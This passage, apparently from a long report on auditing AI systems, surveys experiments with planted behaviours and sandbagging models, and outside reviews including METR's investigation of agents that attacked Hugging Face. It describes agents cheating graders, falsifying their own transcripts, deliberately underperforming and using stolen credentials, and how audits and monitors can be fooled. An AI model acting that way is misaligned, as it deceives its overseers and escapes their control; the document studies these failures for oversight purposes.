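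These probes are much weaker on other kinds of lie. With the most data and access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on new lies that were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who said they wanted to cause harm. When the probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie.

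Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes are partly detecting the instruction to lie. That instruction was in the system prompt, which they withheld from the probes. An auditor with the deployment records could have read the instruction.

### Which tools helped AI auditors

Evidence is useful only if the auditor recognises it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

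They planted each behaviour in two ways, either with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The stricter method also penalised examples of confession.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

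| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (choosing the first words of the reply), with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
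| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, was especially good at exposing models that had learned their behaviour from documents. User persona sampling also tends to bring out the kind of text a model was trained on. These tools let an auditor recover traces of the training data without seeing it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not include a condition in which the auditor could read the data directly.

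Tools that inspect or change activations gave mixed results. One of them was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of patterns called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training keeps the sum close to h while making nearly all the strengths zero for any one piece of text. Researchers, or a language model they use, then look at the texts in which a feature is strong and label the feature. The auditor can read a short list of labels instead of thousands of unexplained numbers.

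A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where models argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. Among document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and led the agent to ask about it. When the agent instead used prefilling with a helper model, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits.

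In other cases internal inspection did not help. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools exposed this, but user persona sampling with a helper model did in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained version. The model began writing messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed the clue. For the models that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

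How the models were trained mattered as much as the tool. For document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for conversation-trained models with the same milder training, and they lowered success by between three and four percentage points for models with the stricter training. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

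Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool shows and what the agent concludes the "tool-to-agent gap". Agents left some useful tools unused. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, they never tried it. Other tools distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated these.

A human reader can close some of this gap. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a game at Anthropic with five versions of Claude. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work without trying to hide it. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's own summary and average scores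 exposed only one saboteur. Transcripts from the other two contained open statements of intent to sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Auditors fared worse when an opposing team was trying to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team built five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes to detect deception in the activations. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the blue team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

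| Model | What it was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate reliably how often auditors would fail in general, but the results show how specific methods failed.

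Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model unless the prompt began with a secret password. It made the mistakes an honest weak model would make, so nothing in its transcripts looked deliberate. The blue team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The evidence against Cedar was in its activations, where deception probes gave raised scores on many tests. The blue team saw these scores, but the red team had also trained Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives, which triggered false positives from the probes. The blue team could not tell the true positives from the false ones and largely ignored the probes.

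Fine-tuning settled whether Cedar was sandbagging. The blue team trained it on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose sharply across the test. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on hacking tasks, where Taylor and colleagues later found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. However, higher scores don't prove sandbagging, because a harmless model may also do better after seeing an example, as Baobab did when it gained 10 points on a science test. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, since the training removes the underperformance whatever its cause.

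After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. Features for errors and hedging appeared more often in these models than in the original Llama model. But the original model's most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the tests contained no such refusals. An auditor relying on that feature could have wrongly flagged the original model.

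Taylor and colleagues also kept the blue team from working out which public model each of the five came from, because the team could then have compared each model with its original. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look bigger. The blue team found Yew suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. One accurate line about its origin would have cleared it, and the blue team already had the original Llama model as its trusted reference.

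*AuditBench* and the sandbagging games test only detection. An auditor can succeed in them without knowing how often the behaviour would appear in real use, how much harm it would do, or what in an ordinary training run could have caused it.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, while a fault that emerges over a long training run may be spread more widely. Internal inspection should therefore work better on planted behaviours, which makes its weak results in *AuditBench* more striking.

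Planted behaviours are harder to detect in other ways. Nobody trained GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people, and users noticed within days. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to admit their behaviours, and the form of that training greatly affected how often audits succeeded. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is most like future models, so they recommend testing tools on every group.

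Sandbagging is especially hard to imitate. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither model had to reason about when to do it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to, and an auditor might then see signs of that reasoning in its chain of thought. It might also resist retraining in a way that Cedar did not, so the success of fine-tuning on one example is encouraging but may not carry over to such a model.

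Most of the games also have a much higher proportion of guilty models than an auditor would normally meet. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, an agent that caught 56.2% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would flag about 18 harmless jobs for every malicious one it caught.

A planted behaviour usually has its own dataset, and for development records this is the most important difference from behaviours that arise in ordinary training. The *AuditBench* training documents describe the planted behaviour thousands of times, whereas ordinary training data contains no such description. Anthropic had the complete records for Claude Mythos 5 and still found no single root cause for its recklessness. Experiments with planted behaviours therefore probably exaggerate what an auditor can learn by reading the data.

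### An experiment on code and documentation

None of these experiments gave source code or documentation to some auditors and withheld it from others. Goyal and colleagues name documentation and logs as resources researchers could add to their method, but did not vary them. Egler and colleagues isolated one record, the fine-tuning data, and their agent had no training code or design documents.

An experiment on access to code needs models whose faults come from the code. The *AuditBench* models are convenient because they and their training data are public, but Sheshadri and colleagues used the same training procedure for all 14 behaviours and changed only the data. An auditor who read the training script therefore could not tell flattery from hard-coding, just as they could not tell apart the two classifiers with identical code. The software that generated the data would give away the answer,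 because its prompts name the behaviour.

Researchers could base those faults on real incidents, such as a reward function with a loophole, an outdated instruction that returns to the system prompt, or a routing rule that sends some requests to the wrong server. For faults in the data, they could use the ordinary-looking datasets with surprising side effects that Ye and colleagues built, since nothing in them states the behaviour. Each faulty system would need a counterpart without the fault, so that false alarms count against the auditor. People who do not know about the faults should write the documentation, so that it does not reveal them.

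The researchers would then assign auditors at random to eight conditions: with or without the code, with or without the documentation, and with queries only or with the weights as well. Every auditor would have the same amount of time and would state what the system will do wrong, under what conditions and how confident they are. The value of the code is

average success with the code − average success without it,

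taken over the other conditions. The same audits give the value of the documentation and of the weights, and also show whether code is worth more to an auditor who can run the model.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If auditors succeed 35.5% of the time without the code, as the *AuditBench* agent did with chat alone, about 360 independent audits (45 in each condition) would usually be enough to detect a rise to 50%. Repeated audits of the same system are not fully independent, so the researchers would also need many different faults. AI agents could do most of the audits, and a smaller group of human auditors could check whether people use the records differently.

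One more group should receive documentation with a false statement, such as one that names the wrong base model or reports a safety test that never took place. Auditors who trust a wrong record could do worse than auditors who have no record.

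## Outside reviews conducted with internal records

In 2026, outside reviewers saw internal records at several leading AI companies. The non-profit evaluator METR published two reviews that used such records. The first assessed the risk from AI agents working inside four companies. The second investigated what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Readers can see from the reviews which conclusions depended on internal records, and how much control the companies had over what METR published. Neither review had a comparison group working without the records, so readers cannot calculate how much the records helped.

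### What four companies supplied

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is about "rogue deployments", sets of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary, the companies answered a detailed questionnaire. METR's own summary does not list source code, training data or weights among the materials METR received.

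METR sorted its evidence under three headings from criminal law: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

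The case for motive rests partly on METR's own tests, in which agents often broke the rules of hard tasks and acted deceptively. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), another machine-generated summary, says that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Cheating also affects the assessment of means, because an evaluator who counted 100 such successes as genuine would overstate the true figure of 84 by about a fifth. Cheating on a test is a much smaller step than starting a rogue deployment, so "plausibly" is about as strong a word as this evidence supports. METR also had examples from real use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or hiding what they had done.

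METR could have run the same tests on public models, and it did run some. The companies also let it test the models their own staff were using and read the models' reasoning when a success looked suspicious.

The conclusion about opportunity depends much more on what the companies told METR. No outsider can measure how much of a company's internal agent activity its monitors cover. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a secondary summary, gives two of the companies' figures: OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic escaped its automated monitors, and Anthropic reported catching over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. These figures seem to measure different things. If OpenAI's refers to traffic that its monitors never see, then

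share caught = share monitored × share recognised when monitored.

A company that monitors 99.9% of its traffic catches about 80% of misbehaviour if it recognises 80% of the misbehaviour in that traffic, but only about 20% if it recognises 20%. An auditor therefore needs each company's coverage and recognition rate, and the recognition rate should be measured on agents that are really trying to avoid detection.

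80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. He found weaknesses in the monitoring. An Anthropic employee had set up the exercise separately from METR's assessment, and METR hoped for similar collaborations with other companies. The exercise gave METR one direct check of Anthropic's monitoring, so its evidence about monitoring was stronger for Anthropic than for the other three companies.

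### The terms of the first review

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval, but the four companies had no right to approve this report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Each company could also withdraw for any reason before approving the release of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies dropped out. If those with the worst results were the most likely to leave, the published findings would be too favourable.

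Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

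METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships with the companies. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions but agrees that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

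### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second review was narrower and went deeper into the records. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate that attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

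The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in internal use or never intended for release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
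7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in July, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the earlier message boards in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

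The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators could not query the main model in the attack, a research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not rerun it with one fact changed. Anthropic's researchers did this for their own incidents by restarting Claude models from points in the transcripts.

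### Gaps in the first datasets

OpenAI originally planned only the first visit, from 29 to 31 July. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of the agents on the message board joined in, because agents that did were more likely to be included.

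After the first visit, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second report to the company, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. From the full set, they could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

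The fuller records also showed that the investigators had misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board. They had taken it for a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They learned this on the third visit, so a review that ended after the two planned days would have missed it.

METR tested whether the final dataset was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the dataset, the chance of picking none of them would be under 1%. The method wouldn't find agents that never posted on this board, and METR and OpenAI both found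 signs that agents had also communicated elsewhere.

Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and agents had deliberately falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the program they thought would grade their work, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. But METR could not rule out subtler cases, and its automated search missed some falsifications it knew about from elsewhere.

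Auditors usually check everything else against the log. After this incident, they also have to check the log itself, preferably against a record the model could not reach. METR could partly do this by comparing an agent's transcript with what appeared on the board. This was weaker than comparing two fully separate records, because the agents could write to the board and METR could not rule out that they had altered it.

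### What the transcripts revealed about motive

METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained them.

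METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the answers would have passed. An auditor with only the grading code would have seen this and might reasonably have predicted that agents with the correct answers would submit them and stop. That prediction would have been wrong because the agents acted on what they believed about the code, which an auditor could learn only from their recorded reasoning and messages.

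### Relying on AI to read the records

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens has about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free computing credits, and METR estimates that the agents used about $400,000 worth.

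The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

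More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because the agent that submitted the change had approval from the other agents on the board.

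GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since its copies made up about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no lying in the analysis but is not confident it would have detected any. An open-weight model from another developer could have read a sample of the same transcripts on OpenAI's own computers, so that none went to a competitor. Different models may share some blind spots, but investigators could have read the transcripts themselves where the models disagreed.

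### How OpenAI could change the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim extracts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

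METR also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

Critics thought these terms undermined the review's independence. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing power, and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite METR again. Some critics argued that no other industry would call such a review independent, and that OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny without taking on the full risk.

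METR considers it very valuable to involve independent researchers early. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts before its own investigation had finished, raised the limits on how fast METR could process them, and twice invited the investigators back to fix weaknesses they had pointed out. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and stands by its findings.

The critics' objections seem strongest on what caused the agents' behaviour. METR published plenty about what the agents did that was embarrassing for OpenAI, so the redactions probably did not hide the main facts. But the agreement excluded the training that produced the behaviour, and the most significant redaction OpenAI acknowledged also concerned that training.

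### What a root-cause inquiry would need

METR's July proposal, as The Decoder describes it, lists the access independent researchers need to find out why a model misbehaved. The August investigators had only part of that access.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
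| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Most of the relevant transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, ablations that remove parts of the training data | None; training was out of scope |

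The two missing items at the bottom would connect behaviour with development records. If a search of the training data found that training had often rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, that would support OpenAI's explanation of the incident. Ablations could then test whether those rewards caused the attack. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

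### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to help readers judge how far to trust such reviews. Each level includes the access of the ones before it.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, chains of thought, some non-public information | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
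| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, records of past incidents, interviews across the company | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent audit teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

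The main difference between the first two levels is the source of the evidence. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they use the company's documents to plan their work but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. For example, they rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys.

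Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026. They guessed that level 3 would become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR employees were among the paper's many co-authors.

On this scale, the *Frontier Risk Report* is a level 1 review with some features of level 2. It examined AI use across whole companies, whereas a level 1 audit usually covers a single system, and at Anthropic it drew on an exercise that tested the safeguards directly. But METR's evidence about monitoring at the other companies came largely from the companies themselves, and METR would have had little chance of detecting deliberate concealment. The companies could also leave the review without anyone knowing.

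The August investigation is harder to place on the scale, because Brundage and colleagues designed it for audits of systems and companies, not inquiries into a single event. The transcripts and researcher interviews resemble level 2 evidence. METR also reached its conclusions mainly from raw records and tested how complete they were. However, it took OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and it had six days on site, whereas level 2 calls for months. It also could not query the model in question, which level 1 normally allows. Overall, the investigation provides level 1 assurance about a narrow set of facts, with better evidence for some of them than a typical level 1 audit has.

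Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logs across a company's infrastructure for level 4 of the scale, which is meant to catch companies that actively deceive their auditors. In the OpenAI incident, the models tampered with their records while the company was cooperating. Auditors of capable agents may therefore need protected logs at the lower levels too.

The cost estimates may also be too low for large incidents. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for an entire level 1 audit and $1 million or more for level 2. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, excluding salaries.

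### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can also get better evidence by staying inside a company for longer. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed them. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge.

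The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the institute founded by Miles Brundage, replied with an open letter on 18 September. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), its conditions include:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors
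- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

The last condition matters politically as well as scientifically. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded and promoted much work on AI risk. Evaluators with different backgrounds would make it harder to dismiss a result because of who produced it.

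Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR's experience partly supports his view about access to people. Its investigators had more text than they could read, and they needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the datasets had been put together.

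But Chiodo worries that evaluators with a badge, a desk and friends at Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short reviews like METR's avoid some of this risk but depend more on the company to choose the data.

Embedded evaluators could also get misleading test results if the model identifies them as staff. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but the reasoning of newer models no longer includes statements about recognising the user, so the change is harder to spot. An evaluator who uses an employee's account should repeat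 some tests from an ordinary account.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

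Another person told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Examples include the reward signals and details of the architecture, such as the number of loops. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has already given up on safety.

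*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two people, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reviews and signs off reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

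Anthropic's exception for new firms matters because the letter's signatories wanted a wider range of evaluators, and most of the additional ones would be new. A right to correct errors would deal with an evaluator's inexperience without giving the company a veto.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was not publishing the underlying information because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details about training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

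On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what the evaluators may receive, depending on the assessment, which includes source code, training and evaluation data, model versions saved during training, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because each evaluator gets only what its assessment needs. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

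METR's first assessment under the agreement covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR's staff will be able to query versions of the model from different stages of the run and read records of its training attempts, so they can look for when a behaviour appeared. The August agreement had excluded that question. Because the assessment covers a single run, its results may not apply to OpenAI's other models.

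In Apollo's review, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims, the first being that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The review's terms deal with redaction more carefully than either of METR's earlier reviews did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, which would let readers know whether a conclusion had lost its main support or only a detail.

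The terms are stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a reward had encouraged models to hide their mistakes, Apollo would have to get OpenAI's confirmation or find the reward in the code or training records before reporting it. If it could do neither, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm the information and how this limited its conclusions.

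## How complete and reliable documentation is, and who may demand it

Apollo can use OpenAI's code and training records to confirm an engineer's remark only if those records are accurate, complete and for the model under review. Outsiders without an agreement like Apollo's depend on what companies choose to publish or what the law lets someone demand.

### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual survey led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, on subjects from training data to economic impact. The average score in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters among the 13 companies.

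| Cluster | Companies and scores |
|---|---|
| Around 75 | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| Around 35 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 |
| Around 15 | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49. About two-thirds of the drop comes from changes in which companies were scored, because secretive newcomers such as xAI were added and some fairly open developers left. The 2025 edition was also the first to revise the original criteria, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, so even Meta's fall from 60 to 31 may partly reflect the revision.

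Companies that submit their own transparency reports score higher on average. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six for which the Index team had to write one. The first group averaged 54 points and the second 25. Open companies are probably more willing to take part, but being asked also seems to increase disclosure, since developers in the 2024 edition released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 points.

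Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. An auditor particularly needs the data records, since they helped Egler's auditing agent more than queries did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others on "upstream" subjects, the resources that go into building a model. This may be because business customers can refuse to buy without documentation.

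### Whether the statements are true

A company earns a point on the Index for disclosing information, whether or not the information is accurate. If one developer publishes an accurate figure for its training compute and another publishes an equally detailed false one, both earn the point. A third developer that keeps perfect records but publishes nothing earns no point. A high score therefore gives an auditor more claims to check.

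*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later evaluation sources. The developers' reporting on subjects such as bias and environmental cost was sparse and often superficial. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but they could not supply missing information about where the data came from or the infrastructure used in training, because only the developer can report on these with authority. Readers can therefore check a developer's claims about a model's behaviour far better than its claims about how it built the model.

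Even behavioural claims can be hard to check from a card alone. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on dangerous capabilities. The models often did well on the tests, yet the companies concluded that the models were safe, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

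Records written honestly can also be wrong. For example, a document stating Anthropic's policy of keeping the chain of thought away from the reward code would have misdescribed Claude Mythos Preview's training, because a technical error exposed the chain of thought to that code.

### Matching files by fingerprint

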